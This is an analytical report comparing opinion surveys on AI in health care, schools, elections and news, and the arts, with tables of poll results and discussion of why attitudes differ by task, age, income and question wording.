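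Estimates of how many people do this vary with the question. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 20% had used AI for medical advice. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports that a quarter had used it for physical or mental health information, according to a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults from late 2025. The US public broadcaster PBS cites a February 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, which found that about three in ten had turned to AI for health information in the past year. Pew's 34% is the highest of the four, perhaps because its list of eight specific reasons reminded people of occasions they would otherwise have forgotten. "Advice" also sounds more serious than "information", which may lower Quinnipiac's figure. The difference between 20% and 34% therefore doesn't measure growth in use.

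In a survey by Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, 51% of respondents said they had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional. This is hard to reconcile with any of the results above, and it exceeds the share who told Pew that they use chatbots for any health reason. Respondents may have counted the AI summaries that search engines show, or the sample may have contained a larger share of AI users than the population does.

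Most people use AI to supplement professional care, not replace it. In the KFF poll, about eight in ten had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year. More than half of the people in the West Health-Gallup survey who used AI for health did so before or after seeing a doctor. But among those who had used it in the previous 30 days, 27% said they hadn't wanted to pay for a visit and 14% said they couldn't pay for one. PBS quoted an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks chatbots whether an ailment is worth taking time off for.

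The 60% who are uncomfortable with their doctor using AI and the 34% who use chatbots for health could be entirely different people, since the two figures add up to less than 100%. The totals therefore don't prove that people say one thing to pollsters and do another. To some extent, the two groups are different people. Among adults who are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, 60% use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned.

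Many people who use chatbots for health, especially young people, are probably also uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment. Adults under 50 are more likely than older adults to use chatbots this way, but those under 30 are the age group most uncomfortable with AI in their own care.

Control could also explain this. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash decides what to reveal and whether to believe the answer, so the user is in effect the human reviewer. Chatbot users also hesitate to share their data, the one thing they would lose control of. Among those who use chatbots for health, 29% would be very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one, and 26% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

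Opinions of medical AI also depend on the alternative. A patient may prefer a doctor to AI, but a person with a question at midnight is comparing a chatbot with a search engine or with nothing. Experiments on medical AI mostly compare it with doctors, which is often not the comparison that people who use chatbots for health are making.

People are much less positive about chatbots as emotional support. Pew asked whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress. More people answered "hurt" than "help" for loneliness (39% to 19%), depression (36% to 17%) and stress (29% to 22%), with around three in ten unsure. Young adults are more likely to use chatbots this way, but they were more worried than the public as a whole about loneliness, and 49% of those under 30 answered "hurt". These results fit the task explanation well. People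 choose this use for themselves, so a lack of control can't be the whole reason for their doubts.

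## Education

Most Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in education, and that majority is growing. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University found that 54% expected more harm and 32% more good. By March 2026, the figures were 64% and 27%. The share with no opinion also fell, from 15% to 9%, so the increase in pessimism came from undecided people as well as optimists. Opinion of AI in daily life worsened about as much over the same period, which suggests that much of the change came from worsening views of AI in general rather than anything that happened in classrooms.

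Pew found in 2024 that schools ranked second among its ten sectors, but with only 24% positive. Unlike Pew's overall figures, Quinnipiac's 2026 results show how differently the two sectors fare among richer and poorer people.

| Household income | Education: more good | Education: more harm | Health care: more good | Health care: more harm | Medicine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 26% | 62% | 34% | 54% | 8 points |
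| $50,000 to $100,000 | 31% | 63% | 47% | 45% | 16 points |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 24% | 71% | 46% | 45% | 22 points |
| Over $200,000 | 34% | 62% | 66% | 29% | 32 points |

People are more hopeful about AI in health care than in education, and the gap is four times as large in the richest income group as in the poorest, mostly because hope for health care rises with income and hope for education hardly does. Similarly, 50% of college graduates and 39% of non-graduates were hopeful about health care, but nearly equal shares (28% and 27%) expected AI to do more good in education. The income groups are small, so any one of their figures could be off by several points.

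Richer people are more comfortable with medical AI, but they aren't much more hopeful about AI in schools. Good access to doctors may explain their comfort with medical AI, but they tend to have good schools too. Either access is not the main reason, or people think AI has less to add in a good school than in a good hospital.

### Support for particular uses

*CTE Programs, Student Belonging, School Safety, and Addressing Teacher Shortages are Priorities* (2025) reports the results of PDK International's yearly poll on public schools, which included questions about the same four uses of AI two years in a row.

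| Use of AI in schools | Support, 2024 | Support, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring pupils | 65% | 60% |
| Practising for standardised tests | 64% | 54% |
| Helping teachers prepare lesson plans | 62% | 49% |
| Helping pupils prepare homework | 43% | 38% |

In education, as in medicine, approval of AI depends on the use. In 2025, tutoring was the most popular of the four uses, 11 points above lesson planning and 22 points above homework. This order would be surprising if people mainly wanted to protect human contact, because tutoring is the most personal of the four uses, while a teacher can check a lesson plan before any pupil sees it.

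Homework differs from the other uses of AI because its purpose is to make the pupil do the work. A patient benefits from a correct diagnosis whoever makes it, while a pupil who hands in a correct essay written by a chatbot may have learned nothing. This difference helps the task explanation better account for its hardest case, the gap between medicine and education. Marking and planning may be as analytical as reading a scan, but when people think of AI in schools, they may think first of pupils using it to avoid work.

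Support fell for all four uses of AI, including by 10 points for test practice and 13 points for lesson plans. PDK interviewed 1,005 people in 2025. In a poll of that size, chance could account for much of a five-point change, but probably not for these two larger drops.

According to Quinnipiac University's *Americans Want College Students Taught AI but Wary of AI Use* (2026), 44% of adults supported colleges using AI to tutor students and 52% opposed it. Support was 16 points lower than in PDK's poll ten months earlier, but the results aren't directly comparable. PDK asked about schools and described tutoring "via interactive computer applications", which could bring to mind the maths software that schools used long before ChatGPT. Using AI to screen college applications was less popular, with 30% in favour and 59% against.

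PDK didn't ask about grading. The nearest evidence comes from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which surveyed an opt-in sample of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. It found that 77% wanted schools to disclose when AI evaluates students, and fewer than 6% disagreed. As in health care, wanting disclosure doesn't mean opposing the use. Nearly as many (76%) wanted disclosure from employers that use AI to evaluate workers and from companies that use it to make decisions about customers.

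The Rutgers researchers also asked about AI's role in five decisions: hiring, loans, parole, college admission and priority for a medical procedure. For each one, fewer than 10% would let AI make the final decision unsupervised, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all, so opposition to AI in the medical decision and in college admission differed by at most nine points. The public's greater acceptance of AI in medicine than in education seems to be much smaller when AI is deciding who gets something.

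Both main explanations of medicine's lead fit this result. The lead may have shrunk because choosing between patients is a matter of judgement, much like choosing between applicants (the task explanation), or because the question was about AI's role and didn't prompt people to think of cures (the wording explanation). A survey could better separate the two by asking, in the same words, about AI that helps a doctor read scans and AI that helps a teacher mark tests.

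### Parents

Parents' answers vary so much from poll to poll that both sides of the debate over AI in schools can cite polls that support them. New York City and Los Angeles announced restrictions on pupils' use of AI in September 2026, and two groups with opposing messages published polls that autumn.

*Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (Terry, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 parents for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that favours tighter rules on AI. In the survey, 56% wanted schools to block pupils' use of AI completely, and another quarter wanted less of it than there is now. The institute's *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools by 3 to 1* reports that strong majorities of parents at every level of education backed a pause. This fits Quinnipiac's finding that graduates are no more hopeful about AI in education than anyone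 else.

In a September poll by the National Parents Union, 77% of parents wanted public schools to teach pupils to use AI tools effectively (Rubin, *Survey: Most Parents Want Students to Use AI in School*, 2026).

These two results conflict less than their headlines do, because parents can want lessons about AI without wanting AI to help with other lessons. The general public makes the same distinction. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults said it was important to teach college students to use AI, though most opposed AI tutors. The union has weaker evidence for its claim that parents don't want bans than for its finding on teaching. National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) supports the claim by citing the 1% of parents who want "zero screen time" for learning, but a parent who is happy with educational videos may still want chatbots blocked.

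A survey by the research organisation Child Trends falls between the two. *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI but Worry About Impacts* (Holquist, 2026) found that 34% of parents of middle and high school pupils expected AI to improve the quality of their child's education in the long run, 36% expected it to do harm, and 17% didn't know yet. Only 13.5% thought schools should not teach responsible use of AI at all.

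That even split is much less negative than the 64% to 27% that Quinnipiac found for education in general. In medicine, people are more uneasy when asked about their own care, but here parents asked about their own child gave a milder answer. The comparison is loose, because Child Trends surveyed only parents and let them say they didn't know yet. It also asked about AI's effect, not about parents' comfort with it, so the results don't show whether parents are as uneasy about AI in the classroom as patients are about AI in the clinic.

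### Teachers and pupils

Teachers are more favourable than the public towards AI in schools. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Walton Family Foundation, which funds education projects, 40% of teachers favoured using AI tools in schools, 28% opposed it and 30% took neither side. Among teachers who used AI themselves, 56% were in favour, compared with 16% of those who didn't. Using AI may have made teachers more favourable, or those who already favoured it may have been more likely to try it.

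Teachers use AI mostly for work that pupils don't see. Gallup found that 37% used it at least monthly to prepare to teach and 33% to make worksheets or activities. Lesson planning is one of the most common uses among teachers, and it is also the use for which public support fell most in PDK's poll. Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that in early 2026 only 18% of teachers had received formal guidance from administrators on using AI, and 34% had received no guidance of any kind.

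Teenagers are the most hopeful group. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. They found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. About a quarter of all teenagers found chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, and only 3% found them of little or no help. Most used them sparingly, and one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

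The same teenagers compared today's AI with people who do various jobs for a living.

| Task | AI better | About the same | AI worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a skill | 34% | 24% | 26% |
| Providing customer service | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 22% | 14% | 38% |
| Making a hiring decision | 15% | 14% | 47% |

Teaching was the only one of the six tasks in Pew's survey that more teenagers thought AI would do better than thought it would do worse, and it scored 12 points higher than diagnosis. If people's feelings about AI in a sector depended on how well they expected it to perform, teenagers should prefer it in schools to hospitals. Pew didn't ask them to rate the sectors, so the survey doesn't show whether they do.

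Young adults are far less hopeful than teenagers. In Quinnipiac's college poll, 63% of people aged 18 to 34 opposed AI tutoring, compared with 43% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more likely to think students use AI to avoid learning, at 58% compared with 35% of the oldest group. Many of them have been students recently enough to have seen how their classmates used AI.

In Britain, the share of parents who believe that their children use AI for homework rose from 47% to 57% in ten months, according to Public First's *Parent Voice Project launches latest report* (2026). The question was about use, not approval, so the rise doesn't show that parents have become happier about it.

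### The reasons people give

Parents in the Child Trends survey most often ranked academic honesty as their top worry, ahead of data privacy. In Pew's survey, 59% of teenagers thought that students at their school used AI to cheat at least somewhat often. That share rose to 76% among those who used chatbots for schoolwork themselves. These figures show what teenagers believe about other students and do not measure actual cheating.

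People disagree about what counts as cheating. Education Week reports a survey in which 52% of parents thought relying on AI to complete school assignments was unethical, while 32% called it innovative and wanted schools to encourage it. The word "rely" probably made the practice sound worse than asking a chatbot to check a draft.

The fear that AI will weaken pupils' thinking is separate from the fear of cheating, because a pupil can let a chatbot do the hard part without breaking any rules. In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll, 83% of adults were concerned that AI would diminish the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves, including 54% who were very concerned. Among teenagers who expected AI to be bad for society, 34% mentioned overreliance or a loss of critical thinking or creativity without being prompted, more than mentioned jobs. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork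 Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) found that 70% of American teenagers used AI for schoolwork, and classed nearly two-thirds of those users as handing over some of their critical thinking to it.

Most people express concern about student privacy when pollsters raise it. In PDK's 2025 poll, 68% opposed sharing student data such as grades or personal information with AI software. *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds* (Prothero, 2025) gives nearly the same figure for parents alone. The Century Foundation's *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools* (2026) reports that 84% of registered voters were concerned about technology companies collecting and profiting from students' data. But the foundation, a progressive think tank, listed six worries about school technology, and at least 80% of voters were concerned about each, so the results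 don't show which worry matters most.

Lost contact with teachers is the reason with the least evidence behind it. Fewer than one in ten of the teenagers who were pessimistic about AI's effect on society mentioned the "human factor", and they meant society as a whole, not school. Pew's June 2026 survey on health care asked adults directly about relationships between patients and providers, and far more expected AI to worsen them than to improve them. Some teachers think AI helps with the human side of their work. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 59% of school educators used AI tools last year, and that 64% of those users gained time for the parts of the job that mattered most to them.

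Adults who are unhappy with American schools seldom blame AI unprompted. When Gallup asked them for their reasons in August 2026, 3% mentioned AI, the same as a year earlier, and a quarter named a lack of teaching in basic subjects (*Work and Education*, 2026). Complaints about teaching methods, including too much time on computers, rose from 2% to 10%, so some unease about AI may be part of a wider dislike of screens in class. Gallup also found that 30% of adults rated schools excellent or good at preparing pupils to use AI, but only 20% rated them that highly at preparing pupils to think critically and solve problems. Many people already believed that schools were failing to teach children to think, which may be why they worry more about AI doing the thinking in a classroom than in a hospital.

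## Politics and news

In Pew's 2024 survey, about half of Americans expected AI to harm elections, and about half expected it to harm the news. The AI experts surveyed were even more negative about both. General questions like these don't show what people had in mind. Someone who expects AI to harm elections may fear that people will use it to deceive voters, for example with a fake video of a candidate, or may object to letting AI take part in public decisions, such as which ballots to reject. Labels might help with fake videos, but they wouldn't address the objection to AI judging ballots.

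Other answers in the same survey suggest that the experts were thinking mainly of false information. They were far less worried than the public about job losses, but 70% were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public.

### Fabricated images, audio and video

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults how the federal government should handle AI-generated images or audio in political advertisements.

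| Preferred policy | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all use | 38% | 32% | 45% | 40% |
| Require disclosure | 45% | 51% | 41% | 46% |
| Don't regulate | 11% | 12% | 12% | 11% |

Altogether, 83% wanted the government to act. Democrats leaned towards a ban and Republicans towards disclosure, but the share who wanted no rules was almost the same in both parties.

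The question covered every AI-generated image or sound, including a harmless drawing behind a slogan. Some of the 38% may want to ban even such drawings, while others were probably thinking only of fake speeches and staged scenes. The question also did not mention free speech, the usual legal objection to such bans in the United States, so support might be lower after a public debate.

People want the government to regulate AI but don't expect it to do so well. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose 20 points to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so the answers probably reflect opinions of whoever is in office as much as opinions of AI.

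In the Quinnipiac University poll, 56% of respondents were very or somewhat confident that they could tell an authentic video or recording from one generated by AI, and 28% said they had shared a video that they later found out was AI-generated.

| Generation (year of birth) | Confident of spotting a fake | Have shared an AI-generated video by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (1997–2008) | 76% | 38% |
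| Millennials (1981–1996) | 70% | 35% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 55% | 25% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 35% | 18% |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 21% | 12% |

The most confident generations were also the most likely to say they had shared a fake. Young people probably share more videos to begin with, so this doesn't show that they are overconfident. People can also only report the mistakes they have discovered, so an older person who shared a fake and never found out would answer no.

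Confidence was lower in Pew's June 2025 survey, where 53% were not confident that they could tell whether AI or a person had made something. Pew's question also covered text and pictures, and text may be harder to judge than video. In the Pew survey, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell the difference.

### AI in campaigns

In a Pew survey shortly before the 2024 presidential election, 57% of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people or organisations trying to influence the election would use AI to spread fake or misleading information about candidates. Only 5% expected people to use AI mostly for good purposes during the campaign, while 39% expected them to use it mostly for bad ones.

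In *Deceptive uses of artificial intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban* (2024), the political scientists Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke divided campaign uses of AI into three groups: running the campaign, reaching voters and deceiving them. They ran a survey and two experiments with 7,635 Americans in total. People disliked most of the uses but objected most strongly to deception. Reading about deceptive uses also increased support for stopping the development of AI, so a fake video may harm people's opinion of AI as well as of the campaign behind it.

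People who learned that a party had used AI to deceive others did not like that party much less afterward. Probably few people will abandon their own side over a fake video. If so, the public's dislike of fabricated media, however strong in polls, gives parties little reason to avoid using it. That would be an argument for the rules that most people say they want.

### AI in public decisions

Many people oppose using AI in public decisions even when nobody is trying to deceive voters. In Pew's June 2025 survey, most adults wanted AI to play no role in deciding how to govern the country. This fits the task explanation, because governing requires judgement about competing aims. Accountability may also matter, since voters can't remove software for a bad decision as they can a politician.

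As with medicines and insurance claims, people seem to care how much harm a mistake could do as well as what kind of work the AI is doing. The clearest recent evidence is a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, in which 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. People split almost evenly on using AI in surveillance for security purposes, with 45% in favour and 44% against. Both uses involve analysing images and other data, but choosing a target can lead directly to someone's death.

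Age made an unusually large difference. Gen Z opposed AI in target selection by 69% to 24%, while the Silent Generation supported it by 47% to 32%. Gen Z also opposed AI surveillance, by 58% to 36%. Its opposition may reflect distrust of the military or of the companies that supply it. A general feeling of helplessness around AI is an unlikely cause, since Gen Z is also the generation most confident of spotting fake videos.

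These polls can't show whether fear of deception or opposition to AI's involvement does more to shape people's views of AI in elections. Quinnipiac offered a choice of laws, while Pew asked how large a role AI should have in governing. A pollster could find out by asking people who expect AI to harm elections what harm they expect.

### News made by AI, by people or by both

The best evidence on news comes from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford. For its *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, region and political leaning, but the respondents came from panels they had chosen to join. The researchers disregard differences of two percentage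 points or less.

Survey respondents rated how comfortable they were "with using news produced in each of the following ways". On average, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 21% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight. The share was 43% for news made mostly by a human journalist with some help from AI, and 62% for news made entirely by a human journalist.

More than a third of people were not comfortable even with news that involved no AI, so some of the low comfort with AI-made news must come from low opinions of news in general. But in all six countries, people were less comfortable the more AI was involved. The drop in comfort was largest in the United Kingdom and Denmark and smallest in Japan and Argentina.

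Opinion has hardly moved since 2025. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway to the original six countries. According to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a set of research notes on the new edition, YouGov ran the survey in August and September 2026. In the survey, 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19% with AI-made news that had human oversight, and 67% with human-made news. Adding three countries may account for some of the small differences from 2025.

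A promise of some human oversight raised people's comfort with mostly AI-made news by only nine points in 2025 and seven in 2026. But in health care, two-thirds of the Americans who were open to AI translating for a patient wanted a human to review the result. The wording explains part of the difference, because "some human oversight" is a weaker promise than a final review.

People may also doubt that anyone checks AI's output. Simon and colleagues found that only 33% thought editors always or often did so before publishing. Among people who strongly trusted the news, 57% thought so, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrusted it. Few people know how newsrooms work, so respondents were presumably judging journalists' honesty. Similarly, the notes on the 2026 edition link pessimism about politicians, governments and news media using AI to a belief that these institutions are dishonest.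 Human review can reassure people only if they trust the reviewer, and Americans trust doctors with AI more than they trust insurers with it.

### Which newsroom tasks people accept

Simon and colleagues also asked about twelve newsroom tasks, each done "mostly by artificial intelligence with some human oversight". The table shows the share who were comfortable with each task and the share who thought news media always or often did it that way.

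| Task | Comfortable | Think it happens always or often |
|---|---|---|
| Editing spelling and grammar | 55% | 51% |
| Translating | 53% | 49% |
| Making charts and infographics | 47% | 44% |
| Analysing data | 45% | 46% |
| Writing a headline | 41% | 37% |
| Turning an article into audio or video, or the reverse | 39% | 35% |
| Researching a story | 38% | 38% |
| Creating a generic illustration | 35% | 36% |
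| Writing the text of an article | 33% | 34% |
| Rewriting an article for different people | 30% | 33% |
| Creating a realistic image when there is no photograph | 26% | 32% |
| Creating an artificial presenter or author | 19% | 20% |

People accept AI more readily for back-office work in news than for anything that replaces the journalist, just as they accept it more readily for clerical work in medicine than for diagnosis. Translation is among the most accepted uses in both fields. Acceptance looks weaker in news, where 53% were comfortable with AI translation, than in American health care, where 78% were open to it. But the two figures come from different countries and different questions, and it is easier to be open to something than comfortable with it, so it is safer to compare the order of tasks within each field than the percentages.

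People may also regard less of a newsroom's work as clerical. Scheduling a medical appointment doesn't affect the treatment, but a headline or a chart is part of what the reader gets. Correcting spelling doesn't change a story's meaning, which may be why it came first.

The task explanation fits data analysis less well, since this is the most analytical job on the list yet scored ten points below editing spelling and grammar. The likely harm from a mistake again seems to matter, because a wrong figure can mislead every reader and do far more damage than a missed comma.

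Answers to the two questions about images reflect a fear of deception. Comfort was nine points lower for a realistic image than for a generic illustration, although the same software can make both. Readers may take a realistic picture as evidence that something happened, and fabricated media in politics is worrying for the same reason.

In the 2024 edition of the survey, people were more comfortable with AI in stories about the arts and lifestyle than in those about politics and international affairs. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that discomfort in the 2026 survey was especially high for commentary and opinion.

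### Cheaper, faster and less trustworthy

Simon and colleagues asked people how news produced mostly by AI would compare with news produced entirely by a human journalist. People expected publishers to get most of the benefits. The scores below are the share who expected more of each quality minus the share who expected less, averaged over the six countries.

| Quality | Net score |
|---|---|
| Cheaper to make | +39 |
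| Up to date | +22 |
| Easier to understand | +12 |
| Unbiased | +1 |
| Accurate | −2 |
| Transparent | −8 |
| Trustworthy | −19 |

About as many people expected AI to make news more accurate as less accurate, but many more expected it to make news less trustworthy than more trustworthy. Fear of factual errors therefore can't be the main reason for the distrust. People may want someone who was at the scene, or someone to hold responsible for a false story. They may also distrust publishers that save money on reporters.

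The averages combine countries with very different expectations. In Japan and Argentina, people expected AI to improve most qualities of the news, while in the United Kingdom they expected it to make many of them worse. The qualities ranked in a broadly similar order everywhere.

### Labels on AI-made news

Most people want to know when they are looking at something made by AI. According to Stanford HAI, 79% of people in a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries agreed that products and services using AI should have to disclose it. As with disclosure in health care, agreeing requires nothing of respondents, so the figure is weak evidence of how much people would use the labels.

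Few people recall often seeing labels on AI-made news. In 2025, Simon and colleagues found that 19% saw them daily and another 9% weekly, although 77% used news every day. The daily share ranged from 6% in the United Kingdom to 33% in Japan, with the United States at 16%. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 24% of people in the 2026 survey had seen a label in the past week. About 15% of people in 2025 said they always or often suspected that an unlabeled news story was made with AI.

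Labelling news articles as AI-generated can reduce trust in the outlets that publish them. In *Or They Could Just Not Use It?* (2023), Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed 1,483 Americans real AI-generated news articles, some with a label saying so and some without. People who saw the label trusted the news organisation less, by about half a point on an 11-point scale, but they didn't rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. More than 80% of participants still wanted news organisations to tell their audience when they used AI.

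Trust fell mostly among people who had trusted the news more to begin with and knew more about how journalism works. A publisher that labels its stories therefore risks disappointing its most loyal readers. Listing an article's sources largely removed the effect, which suggests that readers wanted to be able to check where the information came from.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024). Labelling headlines "AI-generated" made people rate them as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false, and even when a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

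This differs from Toff and Simon's result, where accuracy ratings did not fall. The difference may be because a full article lets readers judge the content, while a headline gives them little information besides the label.

Altay and Gilardi also found that the effect arose because people assumed "AI-generated" meant a machine had written the headline with no human supervision. A label that explains what the AI did and what an editor checked might have a smaller effect, at least among readers who believe it. A bare label gives outlets a reason to hide their use of AI, because an outlet that admits to using it for a translation may lose trust to one that uses it for whole articles without saying so.

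Nearly half of Americans want the government to require disclosure of AI use in political advertisements, but a label that appears on both harmless and deceptive ads may lead viewers to doubt them all. A label saying that a scene never took place would be more useful than one saying that a campaign used AI.

### Getting news from chatbots

Some people now get news from AI even though they distrust it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 13% of American adults used chatbots to get news in February 2026. About three in ten thought chatbots helped keep them informed, and 5% thought chatbots made them less informed.

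The 2026 edition of the Reuters Institute's yearly Digital News Report surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of that report, found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10% in a year. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and it was highest among people who already followed the news closely.

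The growth came largely from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, noted that use was not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States. Pew's 13% is slightly above the global figure, but Pew didn't limit its question to the past week, so its figure would include people who ask a chatbot about the news once a month.

About one person in eight is comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and a similar share or fewer use chatbots for news, so they could be largely the same people. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Overall, 20% trusted news from chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. In the autumn survey of nine countries, Simon reports that 72% of those who used AI for news trusted its answers. People who distrust chatbots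 are unlikely to ask them for news, so high trust among users doesn't show that trying a chatbot makes people trust it.

Even among users, few choose AI because they think it is more reliable. In the same autumn survey, 64% said faster and easier answers were a reason they used AI, while 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

Using a chatbot for news also differs from reading an article that AI wrote, because much of what a chatbot tells its users about current events originally came from human reporters. In the Digital News Report, the most common use among people who used chatbots for news was asking follow-up questions (42%), followed by getting the latest news (35%) and summaries (34%). A third used chatbots to judge whether a news source was reliable. Like people who ask chatbots about their health, these users decide what to ask and whether to believe the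 answer.

Far more people get information from AI without seeking it out. Six in ten American adults told Pew in February 2026 that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. In the 2025 survey of six countries, Simon and colleagues found that half of those who had seen such answers trusted them. Many said in their own words that they checked the answers against other sources, especially on health and politics.

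## The arts

In Pew's 2024 survey, 20% of Americans expected AI to have a good effect on arts and entertainment, and nearly twice as many expected harm. Pew also found in June 2025 that 53% thought increased use of AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% thought it would make them better. Opinion was more evenly divided on problem-solving, with 38% expecting AI to make people worse at it and 29% expecting it to make them better.

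The 53% figure measures expectations about people's creativity, not opinions of AI's pictures or songs. Someone could think that AI paints very well and still fear that fewer people will learn to paint as a result. Among adults under 30, 61% expected people to become worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over. Adults under 30 were less negative about themselves, and were evenly split on how chatbots affected their own creativity, according to Pew Research Center's *Unlike older Americans, adults under 30 are just as likely to think* (2026).

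Most adults in the June 2025 survey wanted to be able to tell AI-made content from human work, but only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could.

Medicine's lead over the arts is larger when people are asked about AI's future impact than about its impact so far. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 22% of respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on the creative arts over ten years and 43% a negative one. The share expecting a positive impact on medical research was 35 points higher. When YouGov asked in August 2025 about AI's impact so far, 32% were positive about creative culture and 43% about health care and medicine, a lead of 11 points. Ipsos also asked about the present and found a nine-point lead.

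Doubts about AI's skill don't explain much of this. YouGov found that 28% expected AI to be better than professionals at creating visual art in a decade, only four points fewer than for diagnosis. People who are enthusiastic about AI in other fields also seem less enthusiastic about it in the arts. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users of AI were 41 points more positive than non-users about medical research but only 12 points more positive about the arts, and 41% of each group expected AI to harm the arts.

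### Finding out afterwards

Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs* describes seven situations in which people learn only later that AI was involved. In one, respondents imagined seeing a painting they really liked, then finding out that AI had made it. Pew asked whether they would like it more, like it less or not change their views.

| What people learn | More negative | No change | More positive |
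|---|---|---|---|
| AI helped write a candidate's speech they liked | 71% | 25% | 3% |
| AI will decide on their loan | 57% | 35% | up to 8% |
| AI wrote a news article they found informative | 56% | 36% | 7% |
| AI made a painting they liked | 49% | 48% | up to 3% |
| AI recommended a doctor's promising treatment | 45% | 41% | 13% |
| A customer service agent was a chatbot | 41% | 53% | up to 6% |
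| AI created a song they liked | 38% | 58% | up to 4% |

The "up to" figures are what the other two answers leave over.

The painting question isolates the effect of learning that AI made a picture, because the respondent has already seen the picture and liked it. About half of Americans thought learning this would lower their opinion of the picture, and half thought it wouldn't. It mattered less for songs, perhaps because people often play music in the background.

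Adults under 30 were the most likely to say they would like the works less, at 66% for the painting and 53% for the song, compared with 36% and 26% of those aged 65 and over. White adults (54%) were more likely than Hispanic (40%) or Black adults (34%) to say they would like the painting less.

### Music, and artists' consent

The French music streaming service Deezer (2025) paid Ipsos to run the largest survey on AI music, which questioned 9,000 people aged 18 to 65 online in eight countries. In the survey, 80% of respondents agreed that fully AI-generated music should be clearly labeled. Deezer benefits if listeners want labels, because it labels AI-generated tracks, advertises itself as the only streaming service to do so, and has applied for patents on its detection methods.

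Large majorities also sided with musicians:

- 73% thought it unethical for AI companies to use copyrighted material to generate new music without the original artist's clear approval.
- 65% thought the law or the industry shouldn't allow companies to train music-making AI on copyrighted material.
- 70% thought fully AI-generated music threatened musicians' livelihoods.
- 69% thought it should earn lower payouts than human-made music.

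The payout question is about what AI tracks earn, not what AI companies should pay artists for training models on their songs. The survey questions were also worded as statements to agree with, and none mentioned a cost to listeners, such as a more expensive subscription.

Deezer reported that 97% of people failed to tell AI music from human music. They heard three tracks, two of them by AI, and judged each one. If passing meant getting all three right, one in eight people would pass by guessing at random, and about 88% would fail. The actual failure rate was higher, which suggests that many listeners took the AI tracks for human ones.

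Some people who opposed AI music in principle were still willing to listen to it. Among people who stream music, 40% would skip a fully AI-generated track, but 66% would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. An American poll for *The Hollywood Reporter* and the University of Miami's Frost School of Music asked whether people would be interested in music created with AI if their favourite artist had made it. *New National Poll on the Future of Music Shows Strong Opinions*, a trade site's account, reports that 52% weren't interested and 32% were. In the same poll, 66% said they never listened to AI music, though few of them can know whether that is true.

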